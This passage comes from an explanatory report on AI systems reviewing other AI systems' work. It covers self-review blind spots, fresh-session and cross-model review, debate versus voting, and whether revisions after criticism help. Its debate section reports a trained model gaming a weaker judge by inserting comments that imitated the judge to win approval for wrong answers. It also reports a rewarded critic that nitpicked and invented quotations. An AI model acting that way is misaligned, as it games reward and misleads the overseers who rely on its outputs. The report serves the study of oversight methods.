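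Tsui's results suggest that a small amount of training can reduce the blind spot. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that contained corrections shrank its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, but most of the test problems were, so the model seems to have learned to reconsider its work in general. The blind spot compares two accuracies, so it can shrink while both remain low. When its own reply to a school mathematics problem contained an error, the model still reached the right answer only 36% of the time.

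Reasoning models of 2025 did much of this reviewing without a prompt. Their blind spot was small and sometimes even negative, meaning they corrected their own errors more often than the user's. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after 4.5% of its own errors, or 79.3% when "Wait" was added. With thinking on, it did so after 89.4%. A reasoning model therefore does some of the reviewing before it answers, so the errors that reach a supervisor are probably the harder ones.

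The 2023 finding that models become less accurate when they review their own answers no longer holds in every case. In the first section's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both became more accurate after self-review. Self-review does less harm in stronger models, but it can still introduce new errors, as it did with Sol.

### Review in a fresh session

Another approach uses the same model as the reviewer but gives it, in a fresh session, only the finished work and not the conversation that produced it. The reviewer therefore cannot rely on the earlier reasoning when it judges the result.

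*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces in Korean (programs, tutorials and presentation scripts), each of which then contained five planted errors. Opus reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. Recall and precision here refer to individual planted errors, not whole answers. F1 combines the two into a single score that is high only if both are high.

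| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a fresh session clearly beat only the second review in the same session. Its lead over a single same-session review was small enough to be due to chance. The first version of the paper claimed more, but that claim relied on one of the three runs. Song later checked the records and excluded a run of same-session reviews because most of its findings also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

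The comparison has other weaknesses. The fresh-session reviews were in English and the same-session ones in Korean, while the scoring program compared their wording with Korean descriptions. The program also counted every finding that did not match a planted error as false, even if the reviewer had found a real defect, so the true precision could be higher in every row.

There is some evidence that a supervisor should not reread its own earlier review, but little evidence that hiding the sub-agent's conversation improves its first review. The chemical-store supervisor would still need the inspection file to catch omissions from the report.

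### Why more rounds added noise

In March 2026, Song tested whether fresh-session review improves with a second round, again using Opus 4.6 and the same 30 pieces of work. The scores are not comparable with the table above because a better scoring program raised them all. In one version, the reviewer asked questions after its first review, a separate session answered them, and a new reviewer read the work with the questions and answers. In another, the new reviewer saw the questions without the answers. In the third, it saw only the work. Song counted the findings from both rounds in every version.

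| Review | True findings per piece | False findings per piece | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.529 | 0.376 |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.607 | 0.303 |
| Second round with questions only | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.591 | 0.293 |
| Second round with the work only | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.620 | 0.263 |

The second round found more errors, but it added many more false findings. Song suggests that the first round had already found the easy errors, so a reviewer told to find new ones listed style issues and unlikely cases. Song also suggests that reviewers who saw the questions and answers drifted off the subject. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings were criticisms of the author's answers rather than the work. Telling reviewers to focus on the work reduced the false findings only slightly.

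The scoring exaggerates the harm somewhat. If two findings described the same planted error, the second one lowered precision. This hurt the work-only version most, because its second reviewer had no access to the first reviewer's findings. Leaving out the duplicates gives an F1 of roughly 0.41 for one round and 0.35 for the work-only version, which about halves the gap.

Whether the extra round is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm. With questions and answers, the second round added about nine false findings for each new true one. If a missed danger does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, as in the city's example, the second round is barely worthwhile. F1 doesn't account for this difference in harm.

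Song scored 0.393, slightly better than one review, by running three reviews separately and keeping only the findings that at least two of them shared. A second reviewer can also help if it has a different job. Song had fresh sessions of the model review a draft of the *Cross-Context Review* paper. One found 15 errors in the numbers and structure but missed the errors in the references. Another, instructed to check the references, found seven with false or incorrect author names and three missing references.

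### Why copies of one model miss the same mistakes

A reviewer in a fresh session doesn't see the earlier conversation, but it has the same training as the writer, so it may repeat the writer's mistakes. TAO's tier 1 agents also face this problem of correlated errors.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared how Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed the same 30 pieces. When one model wrote two reviews of a piece, 52% to 62% of the planted errors caught in either review appeared in both. When Opus wrote one review and another model wrote the other, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Reviews by Opus in the original session and in a fresh session overlapped by 60%, so hiding the conversation hardly changed which errors Opus found, but switching to another model did.

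Two fresh reviews by Opus found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But GPT-5.4 was also the stronger reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, a difference that could be chance. The mixed pair also used the best of Opus's three runs, which found between 29 and 56 errors.

Different models still missed many of the same errors. In that pair, Opus missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65. Some of the planted errors were probably hard for any model to see.

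Song also cites a 2025 study in which Elliot Kim and others analyzed more than 350 models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On questions with four options, they would do so about a third of the time by chance. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a supervisor from another developer may add less protection as models improve.

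A reviewer may also rate a text too highly because it resembles its own writing. This self-preference is separate from correlated errors, which cause a reviewer to miss the mistake. Panickssery and others, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), found that models tend to favour their own writing. Hiding the author's name may not prevent this, since the style remains. Song expected a fresh session to weaken the effect but did not measure it, so these experiments cannot show how many of Opus's misses came from self-preference.

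A reviewer model from another developer makes its own errors. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false findings by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a tool or feature as nonexistent, apparently because it was missing from that model's training data.

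## Debate between agents, compared with a simple vote

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the writer tends to miss the same mistakes, so developers have tried having several agents criticise one another. Researchers use the word "debate" for two methods. In judged debate, two agents argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote. Voting without discussion takes less compute, so a plain vote is the natural baseline for testing whether the discussion helps.

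### Judged debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed judged debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI on tasks that are too complicated to judge directly. It works as follows:

1. Two agents receive a question, and each defends a different answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which they can attack each other's claims.
3. When they reach a fixed limit, a judge decides which agent gave the more true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss.

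A judge who cannot solve the whole problem may still be able to check the one point on which the agents disagree. Debate therefore depends on the hypothesis, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) attributes to Irving and colleagues, that lies are easier to refute than the truth when both sides argue as well as possible. Irving and colleagues support the method with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP, but with perfect debaters it could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. In their first experiment, a simple image classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it.

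Results with real, imperfect debaters and judges have since been mixed. Early debates of one or two turns did not significantly help human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People chose between two statements about a little-known scientific topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it did not improve when a single agent argued for one answer. Guessing would score 50%, and the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. The debate corrected some of those beliefs, but more than four in ten final answers were still wrong.

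Language models did not benefit as reliably. As a judge, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Judges can also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim that frames the case. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

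The study closest to a supervisor's work is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic, running on the same strong model, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also made decisions when it saw only the proposer's defence.

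The critic helped in three of five pairs of models: Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B as judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. In these pairs, the share of wrong answers the judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed roughly the same. In the other two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges there tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Because these problems occurred together in so few pairs, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

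Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers. For example, it inserted comments that imitated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training these appeared in nearly all of its answers. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, and with a critic it did not decline with further training.

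In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Even with a limit and instructions to confirm correct solutions, it ended up nitpicking, because it was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. A developer who rewards a reviewer for objections can expect similar behaviour.

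### Discussion and voting on seven benchmarks

Yilun Du and others introduced a widely used form of multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Its steps are:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent then receives its own answer and the other agents' answers, with an instruction to use them as advice and revise.
3. All the agents revise at the same time, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
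4. The most common final answer wins.

Agents can approach a problem in different ways, so one that makes a mistake may notice it while reading another's reasoning. Early papers reported that groups of debating agents outperformed a single agent. But that comparison changes two things at once, because the group both produces several answers and discusses them. A vote can cancel out scattered errors even if the agents never communicate.

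In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects by also counting the votes before any discussion. Their main tests used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without a reasoning mode. In the debate setting shown in the table, which had the highest average, every agent read every other agent's answer for two rounds.

| Benchmark | One agent | Debate, then vote | Vote only |
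|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| Choosing the best continuation of a text | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful or harmless text | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| Average | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |

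Longer debates did worse. With five rounds, the average fell to 70.5%, below that of a single agent. Results also varied with which agents read which answers, as the later section on team structures discusses.

The vote's lead in this table depends on the arithmetic benchmark. Without it, voting averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. On arithmetic, the individual agents were right only 49% of the time after two rounds, yet their vote was right 76% of the time. Scattered or missing answers would explain this gap better than agents persuading one another to accept the same wrong answers, which would have lowered the vote's accuracy too. One possible cause is the limit of 512 tokens per reply, which could cut off a long reply before its final answer.

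The evidence for voting is stronger with other models. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting averaged 72.4% and the best debate setting 69.9%, and voting still led by more than two points when arithmetic was excluded. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, voting and one round of debate scored within one percentage point of each other. In these tests, debate added little to a vote and sometimes made the result worse.

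Choi and colleagues also found that the scoring method can make debate appear better than voting. Earlier work extracted the final answer from each reply with fixed rules, which sometimes missed correct answers. Under those rules, debate scored 75.3% on school mathematics and voting scored 67.0%. When the researchers told agents to write their final answer in a standard format, voting scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from the extraction rules.

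### Why counting answers does not raise the average belief

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of debate. In this model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. Its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total tally. After each round, the agent looks at everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one to the tally for each answer it sees. Its belief in the correct answer then becomes

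**new belief = (old tally for the correct answer + number of agents who gave it) / (old total + number of agents)**

Suppose that five agents rate the chemical store as "high" or "low" risk, and that "high" is correct. Each agent starts with a tally of 6 for "high" and 4 for "low", so its belief in "high" is 60%. On average, three of the five agents will answer "high". When each agent adds the five answers to its tally, "high" has 9 out of 15, which is still 60%.

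The number of agents who answer "high" varies from run to run, and their beliefs move with it:

| Agents who answer "high" | Chance of this happening | Each agent's new belief in "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 73.3% |

The new beliefs, weighted by these chances, average exactly 60%. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale if the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads equals its own. This condition holds when identical agents all read one another's answers.

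In this example, a majority of the five agents choose the correct answer, "high", 68.3% of the time, compared with 60% for a single agent. If they discuss the case for one round before voting, the figure is slightly lower, at 67.5%, because an unlucky first round pulls all five agents towards "low" together, so their next answers are no longer independent.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers and do not weigh arguments. In the model, an agent that writes only "low" has as much influence as one that explains how a fire could reach the playground. If one agent notices the failed sprinklers and four overlook them, the four have more influence. Real agents could read the explanation, check the inspection file and change their ratings. The theorem describes debates in which correct arguments are, on balance, no more persuasive than wrong ones, so it doesn't prove that debate is useless.

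Choi and colleagues say the agents' average accuracy stays essentially flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. That is true on several benchmarks, but on formal logic the Qwen agents fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic, the average starts at 54.0%, below the 81.4% that one agent scored alone, so the largest change may have come before the first reported average.

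Carro and colleagues found a similar bias towards wrong answers when AI judges built on the same model discussed their verdicts. A judge that was alone in being right often gave in to the others, and was more likely to change its answer than a judge that was alone in being wrong. In groups of different models, the pattern was reversed.

Debate can work very well if correct answers have more influence. In one test, Choi and colleagues prevented agents from changing an answer once it was correct. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate. But this method requires knowing the correct answers in advance, as did the self-correction loops that Huang and Chen's team examined in 2023.

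A practical alternative is to have an agent keep its answer whenever that answer matches the previous round's majority. This raised the average for a two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, close to the 76.9% from voting alone. The rule helped by making the debate behave more like a vote, and voting at the start would have taken less computation.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

A debate uses more computation than a vote on its opening answers. Even if the debate scores higher, the same computation might have achieved more if used for additional independent answers or longer reasoning by one agent. Three papers from 2026 make such comparisons, but none tests debate with models as strong as the best of December 2026.

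*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, April 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that required connecting several facts. Both had the same limit on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while reasoning. In the debate design, two agents answered separately and criticised each other, and a third step chose the final answer. The table averages results for four reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-30B, on two benchmarks.

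| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate has a clear lead only at the 100-token limit, where a model can barely reason. Most of that lead comes from the two Gemini models, for which the limit was not exact. A team calls the model several times, so it produced more visible reasoning than a single agent under the same nominal limit.

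Debate was the strongest of the team designs overall. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark and a budget of 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for a single agent and 45.5% for a single agent told to analyse the question more fully first. Tran and Kiela still judge the single agent to be the best design, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest.

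They also argue on theoretical grounds that an ideal single agent with all the material could do at least as well as a team, because the messages agents write from that material cannot contain more information about the answer than the material itself. But real models don't make full use of what they read, particularly when it contains errors. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random words, a team that worked through the question in steps beat a single agent. They did not test debate in those conditions.

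Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, published in October, consider a more specific cost. A model has a limited window for everything it reads and writes, so each message from another agent leaves less room for reasoning:

**room to think = window − question − fixed overhead − (number of agents − 1) × message length**

If each agent has a window of 2,000 tokens, the question and overhead take up 300 of them. In a five-agent debate, an agent that reads a 250-token message from each of the other four has 700 tokens left for reasoning, compared with 1,700 for an agent that only votes.

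Nguyen and colleagues compared voting with debate in 980 combinations of model, task, window size and group size, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of them. Under a stricter statistical test, voting was clearly better in 57%, debate was clearly better in 0.5%, and there was no clear difference in the rest. Voting led by 42 percentage points with a window of 1,200 tokens, but by less than one point with 6,000. A developer with a larger window can mostly ignore the burden of reading, but debate then only roughly matches voting.

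Their theory also gives a condition for debate to do better than a vote. Suppose that an agent could reach 80% accuracy with unlimited room, but reading other agents' messages leaves it enough room for only nine tenths of that, or 72%. The messages would then have to raise the 80% limit above 88.9% to more than offset the loss. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues found that a peer's message had a small and sometimes negative effect on this limit.

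Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies covering 516 multi-agent set-ups, some of which used debate. On average, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents that could sample several answers or had a comparable budget. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also give several answers. The nine studies include those of Choi and colleagues and of Tran and Kiela, so the reanalysis does not independently confirm their findings. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, so the average may not represent the field.

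Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. Debate scored 56.7%, and voting with the same token budget scored 58.1%. The margin of error for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favor of voting to 3.5 points in favor of debate, so the test found no clear difference.

### When debate can still win

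Judged debate has an advantage when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. In earlier experiments that Elasky and colleagues review, debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, and debate helped the judge more than one-sided advocacy did. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. A supervisor that sees only summaries might therefore benefit from a debate, but giving it the inspection file would often be simpler.

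Discussion should also help when each agent has a different part of the evidence. *PACE* tested this by having five agents choose one of four candidates. The evidence they all shared favoured a wrong candidate, while clues divided among them favoured the right one. After debating, the agents chose correctly in only 18.2% of cases. That was better than the 7.7% from a vote among agents with the same partial evidence, but worse than guessing. A single agent with all the evidence was right in 92.5% of cases.

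The agents failed partly because they did not share what they knew: all five reported all of their private clues in only 6% of cases. When the researcher replaced the agents' messages with ones from unrelated cases, accuracy rose to 24.8%, so the content of the discussion seems to have done more harm than good. A stronger model might share its evidence more fully. But if one sub-agent has the chemical store's fire report and another has the site map, the supervisor should give both documents to one agent before asking for a discussion.

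A mixed team could also do better, since its members may make different mistakes. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of one model different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also mixed Llama and Qwen models, which made the errors less alike but barely improved the vote.

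Debate can gain an advantage over voting when an outside program tests each revision and rejects the wrong ones, because correct answers then survive the discussion and wrong ones can still change. A fair comparison must give the voting agents the same program, because it could also remove wrong answers before their vote.

### What a supervisor can take from debate

The supervisor can get an opposing argument without a full debate by asking a separate agent for a short case against a rating and then checking each claim. For the chemical store, the critic might point out that the sprinklers failed their test and that the playground is 60 metres away. The supervisor would confirm both facts in the inspection file before returning the rating. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that one critique is usually enough if the critic is better than the supervisor at recognising wrong answers and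 the supervisor checks the critic's claims.

In their three successful pairs, recall rose by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. For the city, a similar improvement would catch about four or five more of the 50 wrong ratings. But the models in those pairs solved only 61% to 74% of the tasks, compared with 95% for the city's sub-agents, so mistaken objections would be a greater risk for the city. The critic must therefore be allowed to report no serious fault.

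A supervisor can also use disagreement to decide which answers to check more closely. It should collect the ratings before the agents discuss them, because discussion can hide disagreement. In the *PACE* test on multiple-choice questions, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer after debate for 16.4% of the questions, while five independent answers did so for only 2.4%. Voting on the opening answers would also have used 78.4% fewer tokens than the debate, with no clear difference in accuracy.

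Three sub-agents could therefore rate each site separately, and the supervisor could read the file whenever they disagree. Joshi and Rudow's system for checking chatbot replies used repeated labels in a similar way. The supervisor would still need to spot-check unanimous ratings for shared mistakes.

The supervisor should not let a majority vote settle a split over a possible danger. If two sub-agents rate the chemical store as low risk and the third rates it as high risk because of the sprinklers, a vote would discard the only correct rating. If a missed danger does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary inspection, an inspection is worthwhile when the chance of danger is greater than 1 in 11. A single well-founded warning can raise the chance above that threshold.

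## What happens after a reviewer objects: three experiments

Even when a critic finds a real fault, the system may still end up with a wrong answer, because an objection helps only if the next attempt improves the answer. Three experiments from 2026 tracked whether each answer changed and whether the new version was right.

### Most changed answers are wrong

Nilayam and colleagues distinguished between a model abandoning an answer and finding a better one, two events that accuracy figures combine. They tested five models, including Gemini with its thinking mode off, on school mathematics, hard competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and the AIME, a US school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Three copies of a model revised their answers four times in the debate version, while one model reviewed its own answer once in the self-correction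 version.

The researchers treated any change of answer as a sign that the model had detected an error. This is a loose measure, because a model can also change its answer by mistake or write the same number in another form. When a person checked 30 difficult cases, their judgment matched the program's in 22, and in 28 after the researchers resolved differences of interpretation.

Across the 14 combinations of model, test and method in the main analysis, between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong. The table shows six of the debate results.

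| Model and test | Changes | Changes that ended wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, school mathematics | 426 | 93.7% | 42.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 431 | 84.2% | 36.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1, hard competition mathematics | 848 | 78.7% | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, hard competition mathematics | 294 | 73.1% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 586 | 66.9% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
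| Gemini 2.5 Flash, science | 116 | 53.4% | 68.6% | 74.1% |

The models also differed in how often they changed their answers. On hard competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 changed 9.2% of its answers per round and Gemini only 1.3%, although their initial accuracies were similar. On the AIME, GPT-4.1's rate was 21%.

### Why accuracy can rise when most changes are wrong

GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 percentage points on the AIME even though 84% of its changes were wrong. Each round had 540 answers, from 60 problems, three agents and three repeats. The published accuracies correspond to 198 correct answers in the first round and 244 in the last, a net gain of 46.

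Of the 431 changes, about 68 ended with the correct answer and 363 with a wrong one. If 68 repairs produced a net gain of 46, the debate damaged about 22 correct answers. The other 341 or so wrong changes were miscorrections, which did not affect accuracy. (The count is approximate, because the grading program could not read some answers.)

The share of changes that are wrong is a poor predictor of whether review helps. Nilayam and colleagues predict that adding agents or rounds cannot improve expected accuracy when most changes are wrong, but their AIME result contradicts this.

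They suggest that majority voting explains the AIME gain, most of which came in the first exchange. But a final accuracy of 45.19% is possible with 540 individual answers and not with 180 group votes, so the published figures seem to average over individual agents. A vote could not raise that average directly, but agents could raise it by adopting an answer two others had reached.

### Was damage really rare?

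Nilayam and colleagues report that models rarely changed a correct answer, and that such cases made up less than 2% of all changes. This is hard to reconcile with the nine-point drop in accuracy for their smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B.

The published rates imply that Llama debated 100 problems and gave 900 answers per round, so a fall of nine points is a net loss of 81 correct answers. Only about 27 of the model's 426 changes ended with the correct answer, so it must have changed about 108 correct answers to wrong ones to lose 81 overall. That is 25% of its changes, whereas 2% would be at most eight answers. Unreadable answers affected about 17 of 3,600 steps, too few to explain the difference.

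The self-correction results support the same conclusion. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own science answers, about 43 of its 126 changes ended correct, yet accuracy fell by two points, or 12 answers. This implies that it changed roughly 55 correct answers to wrong ones. The wrong changes therefore include many answers that were correct before review, as well as miscorrections, in which one wrong answer replaced another.

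### The same solver with three different reviewers

Tanveer counted miscorrections and damage separately. As the first section described, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems unaided, and three reviewers then judged the same 100 solutions. Differences between the reviewers therefore can't come from luck in the first attempt. The solver revised each rejected solution once, with these results:

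| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct answer damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer replaced with another wrong one | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer kept | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct answer kept | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total rejections** | **59** | **28** | **2** |

The final accuracies follow from the first two rows and are 52 + 9 − 3 = 58 for self-review and 52 + 12 − 0 = 64 for gpt-oss-20b. If changes were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 0 would occur about once in 2,000 experiments, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about once in seven. The gain from self-review could therefore be chance, and the six-point difference between the two reviewers could be too.

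During self-review, the reviewer rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers. The solver kept its answer in 15 of those cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. In one of those three, the problem asked for a number of circles and the solver had correctly answered 17. The reviewer used an irrelevant theorem about triangles to argue that the number had to be smaller, and the solver changed its answer to 7.

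If the solver had acted on all 18 mistaken objections and got every one of those answers wrong as a result, its accuracy would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%, well below the result without review. Only three cases support the assumption that acting on a mistaken objection makes the answer wrong. Still, a low damage rate may be due more to a solver that rarely acts on objections than to a good reviewer. If a developer switched to a solver that acts on them more often, the same reviewer could become harmful.

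The solver also ignored some good objections, though less often. It kept its answer after 9 of the 41 correct rejections in self-review (22%), compared with 15 of the 18 mistaken ones (83%). One possible reason for the difference is that a correct calculation usually comes out the same when the solver repeats it.

Both useful reviewers greatly increased token use. A problem took 668 tokens without review, 2,207 with self-review and 3,511 with gpt-oss-20b. Each additional correct answer required roughly 25,600 tokens with self-review and 23,700 with gpt-oss-20b.

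The experiment used one solver, one set of problems with numerical answers, and one revision per problem. To stay within a provider's rate limit, Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. A reviewer that cannot see how an argument starts may reject it as unjustified, so the 35% false-rejection rate might be lower with full solutions. Even with the shortened solutions, the rate limit stopped 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews before they finished. Tanveer counted these as acceptances, so that reviewer's true recall may be above 56%.

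### How capable a reviewer has to be

Llama-3.1-8B can solve almost none of these problems itself. As a reviewer, it doubled token use and changed no answers. In one review, it praised each step of a solution that gave 6 instead of the correct answer, 133. Tanveer concludes that a reviewer below some minimum ability is useless. But the exact minimum depends on the prompt. When Llama received full solutions, it mostly returned empty text.

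A weak reviewer did no harm here because it almost never objected and the solver wrote the final answer. It can do more harm if it writes the final answer itself. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) paired 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and had one model in each pair review the other's answer and rewrite it where necessary. Qwen3's thinking mode was off in the main tests. When the weaker model reviewed the stronger one, the final answers were clearly worse than the stronger model's own in 22 of 48 pairs. This happened in 10 of the 13 pairs whose models differed in accuracy by at least 14 percentage points.

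A stronger reviewer may do better by answering alone. Review by Qwen3-8B raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in mathematics by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B alone was 6.4 points more accurate than the two together. Most of the apparent benefit of review came from the reviewer's own ability to solve the problems. Across all pairings, whether the stronger model was the reviewer or the one reviewed, review beat the stronger model alone in only 9 of 96 cases.

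The reviewers tended to follow the answer they were reading. One question amounted to counting the primes up to 31. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 11 when working alone, but as a reviewer it copied Llama's list, which stopped at 29, and answered 10. Across all pairs, on questions that only the stronger model could solve alone, it answered correctly just 40% of the time after reading the weaker model's wrong answer. Telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer first did not help, because it had already seen the other answer.

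Newer models show a similar pattern. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 programming tasks and did not let the reviewer run tests. Reviews by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's programs from 71.6% to 89.7%, slightly below the 91.4% Opus achieved alone. Reviews by GPT-5.5 lowered the pass rate of Opus's programs from 91.4% to 82.8%.

The 12-point gain is real, but it does not show that the pair is better than its stronger model, because Tanveer does not report how many of the olympiad problems gpt-oss-20b can solve alone. If it can solve more than 64, a single call to gpt-oss-20b would have done better than the pair.

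If the budget allows two calls, it may be better to have both models answer separately and then choose between their answers. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small program to choose, using features such as the length of each answer and the probabilities the model gave to its own words. This was cheaper and 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review the weaker one. For the city, this means a supervisor should rate the chemical store from the inspection file before it reads the sub-agent's rating. Its rating then can't copy the sub-agent's mistake, and a disagreement gives it a reason to look closer.

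### Precise criticism that the solver does not use

In Tanveer's experiment, the more precise reviewer also had the better result. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, found the opposite on 4,181 olympiad problems, because the solver left most of the precise reviewer's useful criticism unused. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, in every role and compared four systems:

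- One model answers once.
- One model answers and can try again after a failed submission.
- A planner breaks down the problem, a solver writes an answer, and a dedicated reviewer approves it or sends it back.
- Three agents discuss a shared answer, which any of them can propose to correct and all must approve before submission.

An evaluator that knew the correct answer judged each submission. The last three systems could submit up to three times and received a hint after a failure. Their final accuracy therefore depends on help that a city rating industrial sites would not have, so their accuracy on the first submission is closer to what such a city could expect.

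| System | Correct on first submission | Finally correct | Tokens per problem | Evaluator calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
| One model with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
| Pipeline with a reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Open discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

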